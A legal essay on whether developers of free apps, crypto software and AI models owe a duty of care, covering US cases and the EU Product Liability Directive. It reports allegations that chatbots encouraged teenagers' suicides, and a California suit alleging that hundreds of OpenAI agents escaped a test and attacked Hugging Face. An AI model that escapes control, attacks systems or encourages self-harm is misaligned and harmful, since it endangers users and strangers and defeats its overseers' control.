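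The users struggled to find somebody to sue, because the company that first controlled bZx had dissolved three months before the theft. It had handed control to a "decentralised autonomous organisation", or DAO, whose members vote using digital tokens. Kyle Kistner, a founder, said publicly that when regulators asked the founders to comply, they wouldn't be able to do anything "because we've given it all to the community". Burns held that the token holders had plausibly formed a general partnership. If so, each could be liable for the whole loss.

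That possibility would alarm anyone who helps run an open-source project, but a partnership requires a business run for profit, which an ordinary volunteer project is not. The users alleged that the DAO made profits from trading and lending, and the defendants did not appear to dispute it. Those profits also make bZx a poor example of a gift, even if people could start using it without buying anything. Burns considered profit only in deciding whether there was a partnership. He did not ask what the users had paid when he considered whether there was a duty of care.

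### Uniswap: code that worked as written

Uniswap is software that lets people exchange one digital token for another without a broker. Uniswap Labs, a company led by Hayden Adams, develops it. Anyone can create a token and offer it on Uniswap anonymously, which makes Uniswap attractive to swindlers.

Users trade with a pool that contains two kinds of token. If the pool contains x of one token and y of the other, the software sets the price so that

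x × y = k

where k stays the same from one trade to the next, ignoring fees. Suppose a swindler sets up a pool with 10 ether, a well-known cryptocurrency, and 1,000,000 tokens of a new currency, making k 10,000,000. A buyer puts in 10 ether. The pool now contains 20 ether, so it must contain 500,000 of the new tokens, and the buyer receives the other 500,000. The swindler then withdraws everything in the pool, including the buyer's 10 ether, and the buyer is left with tokens that nobody wants. Traders call this a "rug pull". The software works exactly as its developers intended at every step.

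People who had lost money on such tokens could not identify the swindlers, so they sued Labs, Adams, a related foundation and three investment firms. Judge Failla of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York wrote in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2023) that they had "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant", and she dismissed their claims under federal securities law. According to *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026), by the law firm Croke Fairchild, she accepted that their losses were real but said any remedy would have to come from Congress.

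In *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025), the Second Circuit upheld that part of her decision. One statute imposes liability on people who sell unregistered securities or who, for financial gain, persuade others to buy them. The judges concluded that Labs had done neither, because the tokens belonged to the people who put them into the pools, and Adams's social media posts praising Uniswap's safety were too remote from the purchase of any particular scam token. Another statute lets people cancel unlawful contracts, but the contract at issue was between the buyer and the token's issuer or another supplier of the pool. The judges agreed with Failla that it "defies logic" to hold the author of computer code liable under that statute for someone else's misuse of the platform.

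They sent the state-law claims back to Failla, who had declined to hear them. She dismissed those too on March 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026). The plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the defendants actually knew of the fraud, deceived consumers or were unjustly enriched, according to The Block's *Uniswap wins full dismissal in long-running scam token class action*.

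The Uniswap rulings are weak precedent for negligence cases, although Uniswap's head of policy, Brian Nistler, called the 2026 ruling "another precedent-setting" decision. The Second Circuit's 2025 decision was a summary order, which does not bind later courts, and the claims it rejected concerned securities. The 2026 ruling depended partly on whether the defendants knew of the fraud, but a person can be negligent if they should have known of a danger, even if they did not. The plaintiffs had earlier alleged that Labs was aware of the scams and did nothing to stop them. In a negligence case, that awareness would help show that the harm was foreseeable, but the plaintiffs would still need to establish that Labs had a duty to prevent it.

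The decisions did not depend on whether Uniswap was free. Traders paid a 0.3% fee on each trade, which went to the people who supplied the pools. The software included a switch that would divert a sixth of that fee to Uniswap, but as of Failla's 2023 ruling nobody had turned it on. Both courts compared Uniswap to a stock exchange on which somebody sells fraudulent shares. Stock exchanges charge fees, so the comparison would apply equally well if Labs had collected one.

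Uniswap Labs had more control over its website than over the underlying software. Every version of the software remains on the blockchain indefinitely, and other developers can build it into their own applications without permission. People could also trade through the website, where Labs had restricted access to some tokens. An AI company that publishes a model's weights and also offers the model as a chatbot similarly has more control over the chatbot than over the published weights.

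### Accellion: a duty to people who were not customers

Accellion sold software that organisations used to send large files. Hackers found flaws in it, broke into the systems of Accellion's customers and stole personal information about many other people. Some of those people sued Accellion, although they had never dealt with it. In *In re Accellion* (2024), a federal trial court in northern California let their negligence claim proceed. Accellion's control over the security updates supported a duty to them as well as to its customers.

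Accellion's customers had paid it, but the people who sued it after hackers stole their data had not. If a duty of care depended on payment from the injured person, they would have had no claim. A company with paying customers can more easily afford to maintain its software, but these plaintiffs were in the same position as someone harmed by a flaw in a free program.

| Case | Developer's control | Promises | Loss | Who did the harm | Outcome |
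|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, England | Passwords to the official code; extent of control disputed | No commitment to keep making changes | Money | Unknown hackers, allegedly | Duty arguable; claim dropped before trial |
| bZx, California | Keys to users' funds | No need to worry about hackers | Money | A hacker who tricked a developer | Negligence claim allowed to proceed |
| Uniswap, New York | Its own website, but not what others did with the code | General praise of the platform's safety | Money | Anonymous token issuers | Securities and state-law claims dismissed |
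| Accellion, California | Security updates | None directly to the people who sued | Personal data | Hackers who exploited flaws | Negligence claim allowed to proceed |

A third party did the harm, or allegedly did, in all four cases, and that did not always protect the developer. The negligence claims against bZx and Accellion survived because the hackers had exploited weaknesses the defendants could have corrected. The swindlers who used Uniswap did not need to exploit a flaw, and Tulip did not say that its hackers had found one in bitcoin's software. But the Uniswap plaintiffs relied on different laws, so their defeat does not show how a court would have decided a negligence claim.

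The two Californian rulings are also only preliminary. They mean that the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, could support a duty of care. Neither court found that a defendant had been careless.

### Weights that the developer cannot recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights has much less continuing control than bZx or Accellion had. Birss's argument for a duty to fix bugs does not apply to copies that other people have downloaded, because the developer does not prevent them from correcting those copies.

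However, the developer usually still controls the page where people download the model. It can post a warning there, replace the weights with a corrected version or take them down. Suppose the developer learns that the model recommends dangerous doses of a painkiller, but leaves the page unchanged for another six months. Someone who downloads the model during that time and is injured could argue that the developer should have used its control of the page. Falk's remarks about fixing known bugs give this argument some support, though she said only that such a duty was conceivable.

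The person with liver damage can make a simpler argument, that the developer was careless in publishing the model. This argument does not require the developer to have any control after release. Publishing is an act, so Falk's objection to claims about failures to act would not apply. The loss results from a physical injury, so an English court would not require the kind of special relationship that Tulip needed. Also, no hacker or swindler intervened.

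Someone who would otherwise have read the correct dose on the packet is worse off for having asked a model that gave the wrong one. The developer could not reasonably reply that it was only offering help and that at worst the model failed to make the user better off, though that would be a reasonable answer if the model had refused to discuss medicines.

A developer has a better defence when someone deliberately misuses its weights. A poisoner who uses a model to find a lethal dose is more like the swindlers on Uniswap, and English law does not usually require people to prevent crimes by strangers they do not control. The victim would have to rely on an exception, most likely that the developer created the danger by publishing the model. Falk mentioned that exception but did not need to decide how far it extends, because Tulip did not allege that the Bitcoin developers had created or increased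 any danger.

If duties depend only on control, a developer can avoid them by giving control away, as Kistner apparently hoped to do with regulators. Burns was unsympathetic to that plan when he considered whether the token holders were partners, but it was not part of his reasoning about the duty of care. A court could instead require care in the decision to give up control. A person who lets a dangerous dog off its lead cannot escape liability by saying the dog was out of reach when it bit someone. A claimant would still have to show what a careful developer would have discovered before publishing the weights. These four cases offer little guidance on that, because the claimants complained mainly about the defendants' conduct while the software was already in use.

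## Free chatbots and apps: Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025)

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a death, unlike the disputes over bitcoin, bZx and Uniswap, which were about money. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on an app that anyone could use for free. Garcia sued in a federal court in Florida, and in May 2025 the judge had to decide whether the app's developer could owe Sewell a duty of care, whether the app was a product, and whether a chatbot's output was protected speech.

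### What Garcia alleged

The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises Garcia's allegations, which no jury ever tested and which the judge had to treat as true at that stage.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a conversational language model called LaMDA while they were engineers at Google. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into what such a model wrote. The two engineers left and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character A.I., let people chat with imitations of fictional characters and celebrities. The characters stuttered, displayed dots as if they were typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds. It was free, but a premium version cost $9.99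 a month.

Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He left his school basketball team, spent more time alone and eventually paid for the premium version, which replied faster. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was to blame. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked his favourite character what it would think if he came home to it right away. The chatbot encouraged him, and he killed himself moments later.

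Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, and later dropped a claim against Google's parent company. Google had supplied the app's computing power and, in August 2024, agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character Technologies' model and rehire the founders.

### A duty based on release and control

Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including negligence. The defendants had argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell. Florida law does not usually hold one person liable for another's suicide, but it makes an exception where the defendant had taken custody of the person who died, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of Sewell, but argued that the company's control over the app was enough. Conway found no authority for extending the exception that far.

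She relied instead on a broader rule from *McCain v. Florida Power Corp* (1992), under which a duty arises whenever someone's conduct creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm to others. Florida courts also require the defendant to be able to control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers. Conway concluded that "by releasing Character A.I. to the public" they had created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it.

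This test is much easier to meet than the one Tulip Trading faced in England, mainly because *Garcia* involved a death and a positive act. Conway did not decide whether the defendants had been careless or whether more care would have saved Sewell.

### Design and content

Strict product liability in Florida follows § 402A of the Second Restatement, which does not define a product. Section 19 of the Third Restatement defines one as tangible property "distributed commercially for use or consumption", plus other things whose distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. For example, they rejected product liability claims alleging that video games had inspired killings.

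Conway therefore separated Garcia's complaints about content, such as the sexual messages and the remarks about suicide, from her complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters behave like humans. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design. One of her precedents was a Florida trial court's ruling that the Lyft app was a product, in a case where it had allegedly distracted a driver who hit somebody.

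Law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction "completely nonsensical". He thinks online services can never be products, and that nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app expresses. He has a point about the human mannerisms, since a chatbot's stutter consists of words. His argument is weaker for age checks, which a developer can add without changing the chatbot's replies. He also wrote that the First Amendment prohibits mandatory age checks online, but weeks later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites.

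The distinction would weaken the case of the person in the painkiller example, whose complaint is about the answer itself. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a guide to wild mushrooms, ate a poisonous one and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. The victims lost even though they had bought the book.

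But *Winter* may not protect an AI developer, because the publisher had neither written nor edited the guide, whereas a developer trains the model that writes the answer. The court also contrasted books with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product too. The patient could use that remark against a chatbot built to give medical advice, but less easily against a general-purpose one. Negligence looks like the better claim in either case.

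### Whether the price mattered

Conway's reasoning on duty and product liability did not depend on what Sewell had paid. She noted that the app was free and that he later subscribed, but she did not separate the harm he suffered before subscribing from the harm afterwards, which she would have had to do if free users were owed less care. By her account, the defendants argued that the app was a service, that they had no special relationship with Sewell and that the output was speech. All three arguments would apply equally to a paid app.

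The ruling does not formally reject the argument that a free app deserves leniency, because nobody seems to have made it. The case is still useful evidence, since the defendants had experienced lawyers and good reason to raise any defence that might work.

Payment did matter to a separate claim for unjust enrichment, which lets a person recover a benefit that someone else has unfairly kept. Garcia alleged that the defendants had received Sewell's subscription fees and large amounts of his personal data, and had used the data to hold his attention and improve their models. Character Technologies replied that he had received premium features in return. Conway was not prepared to say that access to the app was adequate compensation for the data, so she let the claim continue. Goldman objects that courts do not normally ask whether a bargain was good, and that nearly every business keeps its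 users' data to improve what it offers.

That objection may well defeat the unjust enrichment claim. But if data is part of an ordinary commercial bargain, as Goldman says, it is harder for a company that collects it to call its free app a gift.

### How a free app can be a commercial product

The Third Restatement's rule for businesses that sell "or otherwise distribute" products can cover a free app that promotes something else the company sells. Character A.I.'s free version could attract customers to the premium one, and Sewell later subscribed. Other free apps make money by showing advertisements or collecting data that improves a product the company sells to somebody else. Under EU law, software supplied in exchange for personal data can also be commercial.

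Florida still uses the older § 402A, which is limited to sellers, so a defendant there could argue that it sold nothing to a free user. But Florida's Supreme Court has extended the section to businesses that rent out products, because the same reasons for strict liability applied to them. A federal magistrate judge used similar reasoning about Grindr, a dating app, and recommended treating it as a product partly because its developer "generated revenue and profits" from it. The parties ended that case before the trial judge adopted the recommendation.

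Strict liability would probably not cover some free chatbots, even if courts treat software as a product. An example is a charity's chatbot that carries no advertisements, keeps no data and promotes nothing for sale. A user injured by its advice would have to prove negligence, but the rule in *McCain* applies to any "human endeavor", commercial or not.

### Chatbot output as speech

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case, because users have a right to receive a chatbot's output. Conway allowed them to assert their users' rights. But she said they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and had relied on undeveloped comparisons with video games and social media.

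Conway drew on Justice Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett wondered whether a person has made an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to determine which ones qualify. Conway thought Character A.I.'s output raised a similar doubt, and was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that it was speech.

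Goldman considers this plainly wrong. He argues that strings of words are speech by definition, and that the real uncertainty is about who is speaking. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, describes Conway's analysis as cursory. Their criticism is strong with respect to the words themselves, since people plainly use chatbots to get ideas and information. But calling the output speech would not necessarily defeat a negligence claim. A doctor can be liable for carelessly telling a patient to take too much of a drug, even though the doctor does the harm by speaking.

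No appeal court reviewed the ruling. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of January 7, 2026 announced a settlement between Garcia and all the remaining defendants, who also settled four other cases. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) describes the agreement as "in principle". According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

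### From Snapchat's speed filter to the social media trials

The distinction between design and content draws heavily on an earlier case about a free app. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. Two of the families sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, for negligent design. They alleged that Snap knew many users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles an hour.

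The trial judge dismissed the families' claim because of Section 230, a federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's content. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) because the claim concerned a feature that Snap had designed, and Snap could have met its duty to design a reasonably safe product without changing or removing anything its users posted. The court did not decide whether Snap had been careless or had caused the crash, and it did not consider what the young men had paid for the app.

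Thousands of lawsuits now similarly allege that social media companies designed their services to be addictive. Most of these services are free to users and earn their money from advertisers. Judges have disagreed about whether the services are products. In 2023 a federal judge in California examined the features one by one and found several comparable to tangible goods. A state judge decided the same year that Facebook was more like a service. Another state judge, who oversees the coordinated cases in Los Angeles, rejected the product liability claims but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence.

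The first of the Los Angeles cases to reach trial ended on March 25, 2026 (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

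The verdict is stronger evidence than *Garcia* that a company can owe a duty of care to people who use its service for free, because the jury heard the evidence and found a breach. But an appeals court could reverse it, and one jury's decision does not bind other courts.

Most of the other large sums come from settlements, which do not establish that anyone broke the law. In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every US state and territory over harm to teenagers. Claims Journal values the settlements at up to $18 billion, while Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports $17 billion. The settlements cut short a federal trial at which Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, and Meta agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers.

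A second Los Angeles trial was to test the claims of two teenagers who said they had started using YouTube as early as age three. They blamed features such as autoplay and endless scrolling for their compulsive habits. YouTube and TikTok settled with both teenagers before the trial. Meta settled with one teenager days before the trial and with the other on October 30, after jury selection had begun. This left Snap as the only defendant.

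In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay an even larger award, $25 billion, after a jury found that the company had misled Facebook users about their privacy and its handling of hate speech. The award has little to do with the duty of care. Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* reports that the state attorney general thinks it may be the largest a single state has won against the company. Meta said it would appeal.

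### ChatGPT and the terms of use

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims for negligence and strict product liability, based on duties to design ChatGPT safely and warn users of its dangers.

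In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It relied partly on the terms of use, which prohibited anyone under eighteen from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone at all from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also cited the terms' instruction not to treat ChatGPT's output as the only source of information. It added that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than a hundred times to seek help.

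The same terms cover people who pay for ChatGPT, so this defence does not depend on price. It is weaker when the user is a child, because American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts. Garcia cancelled, on Sewell's behalf, any contract he might have made with Character Technologies. OpenAI can still use the terms to argue that Adam misused ChatGPT, but his parents can reply that a company with so many teenage users should have expected some of them to ignore them.

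Another suit involves harm to people other than the user. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This argument concerns foreseeability and control, and it would be the same if he had paid for a subscription. A victim who never used ChatGPT also has not agreed to its terms.

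States have also sued. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida sued in June for negligence, defective product design and deceptive trade practices, accusing OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT despite knowing it was harmful. Florida also wants an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under thirteen without their parents' consent. On October 14, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of their claims are similar to those Meta had just settled. Two days after the states filed, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents injured users and their families, announced three more negligence suits, including one over the death of a fifteen-year-old. These are all allegations, and OpenAI can contest them.

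### California's suit over unreleased models

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over models it had not released to anyone. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped a test and attacked the site for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has allegedly admitted losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing.

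California is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights shared by the whole community. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. The suit does not include a negligence claim, but much of the complaint reads like one. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their usual safeguards for testing and failed to monitor them properly.

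Neither price nor terms of use could be much of a defence here, because OpenAI had not supplied the experimental models to the public and Hugging Face was the target of the attack, not a user. If the allegations are true, a developer can endanger strangers before it decides whether to sell a model, offer it for free or publish its weights.

### What a host can do

Companies that keep control of their chatbots and apps can change them after release, which makes it easier to argue that they should have prevented the harm. Character Technologies could have checked ages, read warning signs in its users' conversations or changed its characters' behaviour for everyone at once. Meta can remove autoplay from every copy of Instagram. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that after the Raines sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta,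 said OpenAI was working urgently to change ChatGPT.

Conway's test requires a defendant to be in a position to control the risk, and a developer that publishes a model's weights is in that position only until it releases them. Most of the precautions at issue in these cases require hosting the model, so the cases offer little guidance on weights that other people are already running.

Part of Conway's ruling on Google comes closer to that situation. Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of Character A.I. and was liable for it, as the maker of a faulty brake can be liable for a car crash. Conway said Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. She compared this to a company copying the wording of a rival's drug label. The claim survived because Garcia also alleged that Google had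 contributed its own technology to the app and provided computing services that met the app's specific needs.

Published weights are more like a component than the technology in that example, because an app that uses them runs the developer's actual model, but the developer may not know the app exists. Goldman worries that the ruling could make model developers strictly liable for whatever other companies build, and lead them to stop letting others use their models. The rule Conway applied is narrower. The supplier is liable only if the component was itself defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. A developer that published sound weights and had no further involvement would not meet either condition.

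## The EU Product Liability Directive: commercial activity, not price

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products that they supply commercially, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". A company that gives away a model can therefore owe an injured person as much as a company that sells one. In Florida, by contrast, strict product liability formally depends on a sale, so someone injured by a free app may have to argue about how its developer makes money.

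A directive requires EU member states to pass their own laws. The Product Liability Directive consists of articles, which are binding, and recitals, which explain the articles and help courts interpret them. Much of what matters to developers of free AI appears only in the recitals, and no court has interpreted them yet.

### When the new rules begin

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into force. Article 2 applies the Directive to products placed on the market "after" that date, and Article 21 keeps the 1985 directive in force for products placed on the market "before" it. Read literally, neither directive covers a product first placed on the market on 9 December. Austria's draft law avoids this gap by covering products supplied after 8 December.

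Germany's parliament passed a new Product Liability Act to implement the Directive on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article by an Austrian who builds software for a small business. Austria was late. Consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Because a directive cannot itself impose obligations on private companies, an injured Austrian could not rely on the new rules against a developer until Austria passed its own law. The courts would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the Directive as far as they could, and the injured person might have a claim against the state for the delay.

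Many well-known open models, including Kimi K3, came out before the deadline. Whether they will come under the new rules depends on what counts as placing software on the market. EU guidance on ordinary goods counts each item separately, so a new toaster made to an old design is placed on the market when the maker first supplies that toaster. If courts treat each download as a separate item, somebody who downloads an old model in 2027 could rely on the Directive, but if they count only the first upload, the model will stay under the 1985 rules permanently. Hosted chatbots are simpler, because recital 40 treats a substantial modification made through an update as a new release on the day it happens.

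### Defects and unexpected behaviour

Lawyers argued for years over whether software was a product under the 1985 directive. Article 4 of the new Directive expressly defines software as a product. Recital 13 gives AI systems as an example and includes software whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The developer of the software counts as its manufacturer.

The injured person must prove a defect, but not carelessness. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must judge this by the expectations of the public at large, considering how the manufacturer presented the product and how people would foreseeably use it. A model advertised for medical advice would surely fail the test if it recommended twice the correct dose of a common painkiller. The developer of a general-purpose model could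 reply that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes, but questions about medicines are easy to foresee, and under recital 31 a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe merely by attaching warnings to it.

A developer might argue that people expect less safety from a free model. Price is not among the circumstances listed in Article 7, but the list is not exhaustive, and people may reasonably expect less safety from a rough research release than from a finished product. That argument depends on how the developer presents the model, so it would not help a company that offered the same polished chatbot to paying and non-paying users.

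Under Recital 32, which covers products that learn or acquire new abilities, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. The developer therefore cannot escape liability by showing that nobody programmed the model to recommend the wrong dose.

The developer may still have a defence under Article 11 if the defect was undiscoverable. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the developer knew. Researchers have known for years that language models invent facts, so this defence looks weak if a model gives a wrong dose. It might succeed if a model harmed somebody in a way that no researcher had seen or could have found. Article 18 lets member states withdraw the defence for particular types of product.

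Manufacturers are not normally liable for defects that arise after release, but Article 11 makes an exception for defects in software still within the manufacturer's control, including those caused by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. A hosted chatbot is plainly within its developer's control, and downloaded weights may be too. Article 4 defines control to include "the ability to supply software updates", and a developer can usually post corrected weights on the page where people found the originals, although it cannot install them on anybody's computer. Recital 51 excuses a manufacturer whose customer fails to install an update that it has supplied. This suggests a developer that discovers a dangerous fault could protect itself from liability for later harm by publishing a correction, but only if the fault arose after release. A correction would not protect the developer of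 a model that recommended double doses from the start, because that model was already defective when released.

### The test of commercial activity

Article 4 defines making a product available as supplying it for distribution, consumption or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment. Recital 26 gives the example of products supplied free in a sponsoring campaign, which still have an economic character.

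Article 2 of the Directive excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 explains that the aim is to avoid hampering innovation and research. It adds some guidance:

- Contributing to open-source software does not count as making it available on the market.
- Putting the software on an open repository does not count either, unless the supplier does so in the course of a commercial activity.
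- Non-profit organisations generally supply open-source software outside a business context, though they can act commercially too.
- Supply in exchange for a price is commercial. So is supply in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

The exception for personal data is narrow. It does not cover a developer that uses people's conversations to make its next model more knowledgeable, because that use goes beyond improving security or compatibility.

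Under recital 15, a company that builds a volunteer's free software into a commercial product has to compensate anyone injured if the software makes that product defective, and the volunteer does not. The German government's bill of February 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, put this rule in the Act itself. This division of risk is sensible because the company chose the component, could have tested it and earns money from the product. It also addresses the old worry that unpaid programmers with no insurance would be liable.

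### Four releases

Suppose a student retrains a model to answer medical questions and posts the weights on a public repository under a standard open-source licence. The student charges nothing, collects no data and has nothing else to sell, so the release falls outside the Directive. A company that then puts the model into a health app is liable for the app's wrong answers. The student's position could change if they began selling access to a hosted version, because the free weights would then help advertise it.

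A non-profit laboratory that publishes a model for researchers is probably also outside the Directive, but non-profit status does not guarantee this. A laboratory that offers a free demonstration and trains later models on what visitors type has supplied software in exchange for personal data if those conversations identify people. A non-profit that releases a small model to attract customers for a larger one would also struggle to deny that it was acting commercially. If non-profit status were enough, a company could avoid liability by setting up a foundation to publish its models.

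The hardest of these releases to classify is an open-weight model that a company publishes to promote its paid cloud service. Nobody pays for the weights, and people can run them without giving the company any data. The Directive probably still covers the model, because a release meant to win cloud customers is much like the promotional supply in recital 26. The company's best counterargument is that recital 14 does not treat posting on an open repository as commercial in itself. Januschewsky would not expect the exclusion to cover a free tool offered on a business's own website, but admits some doubt. The company's marketing plans would be useful evidence. The case for coverage is weaker if a company publishes a model only to support a scientific paper and sells nothing related to it.

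The Directive covers a free chatbot that uses personal data. Most chatbots run on proprietary software, so the open-source exclusion doesn't apply to them, and their use of data is only further evidence of commercial activity. If a company ran a free proprietary chatbot to promote its brand, the Directive would cover it even if the company deleted every conversation.

If the developer in the painkiller example is a company promoting its paid services, the subscriber, the chatbot's user and the person who downloaded the weights could probably all rely on the same strict liability. The Directive therefore treats these three people more equally than American product liability law does, but it treats the company very differently from the student.

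Many developers of open models are outside Europe. They remain liable, but an injured person may prefer to sue somebody closer. Article 8 also makes importers and the manufacturer's appointed representative in the EU liable. If no responsible business in the EU can be found, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. A site that hosts models for download might qualify as a distributor, but the directive was not written with such sites in mind.

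### Are weights software or information?

The Directive does not define software. Recital 13 distinguishes software from information, which is not a product, and lists the content of media files and e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples of information. A file of weights does not fit neatly into either category, because it consists of numbers that do nothing until another program loads them and performs the calculations.

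A developer could argue that weights are data rather than software. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of digital products, defines software as computer code, and nobody writes weights as code. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, distinguishes a model from an AI system, which needs further parts such as a user interface. Recital 13 of the Product Liability Directive includes AI systems, but not models, in its examples of software. The AI Act's description of open-source licences, reproduced in Interoperable Europe's *Overview of EU legislation on free and open source software* (2024), refers to "software and data, including models", which leaves unclear whether a model is software or data.

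The better argument is that weights are software. Recital 13 justifies including software by its ability to cause damage "through its execution". People read an e-book, but a computer executes the calculations that the weights specify, and these determine what the model does. The Directive also treats a design file for a 3D printer as a product, although that file is also useless without a machine to process it. The German government explained that leaving software undefined keeps the law open to future technical developments. It would also be odd if a developer were strictly liable for a model it hosted but not for the identical model once somebody downloaded it.

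The dispute matters less when another company has built the weights into an app. The app is software, so its maker is liable however the weights are classified. The developer of the weights might be liable as well, because Article 4 defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product. The developer would still have a defence if it had never placed the component on the market.

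Even if weights are software, the developer could argue that the harmful answer is information. In *Krone* (2021), a case from Austria under the old directive, a newspaper column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the incorrect advice was a service and had no bearing on the safety of the printed paper.

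A chatbot's wrong painkiller dose looks very similar to the newspaper's wrong advice in Krone. But the Court was interpreting a directive that covered only physical goods and electricity. Software now counts as a product, and a chatbot's function is to generate answers, whereas a newspaper only carries what people have written. If a chatbot's answers could never be evidence of a defect, recital 32's rule on unexpected behaviour would have little effect on chatbots. Krone's reader would probably still lose under the new rules, because recital 13 excludes information. The patient with liver damage has a better case, but a court will have to decide it.

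### Licences with restrictions

Recital 14 describes open-source licences as giving anyone the freedom to run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. Many model licences do not go that far. Llama 3.2's licence prohibits some uses and excludes very large companies, and Kimi K3's requires some businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. It is also unclear what sharing a model's "source code" means. People can run and retrain a model with its weights, but they would need the training data and training code to see how the developer made it.

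The licence has limited importance for liability. A company that publishes weights to promote its business is probably acting commercially, so even a perfect open-source licence would not bring it within the exclusion in Article 2. A student who allows only research use may also fall outside the exclusion, but has a complete defence under Article 11 because the student has not placed the model on the market. The main difference between the defence and the exclusion is that the student would have to prove the defence, and could not rely on recital 14's assurances about repositories.

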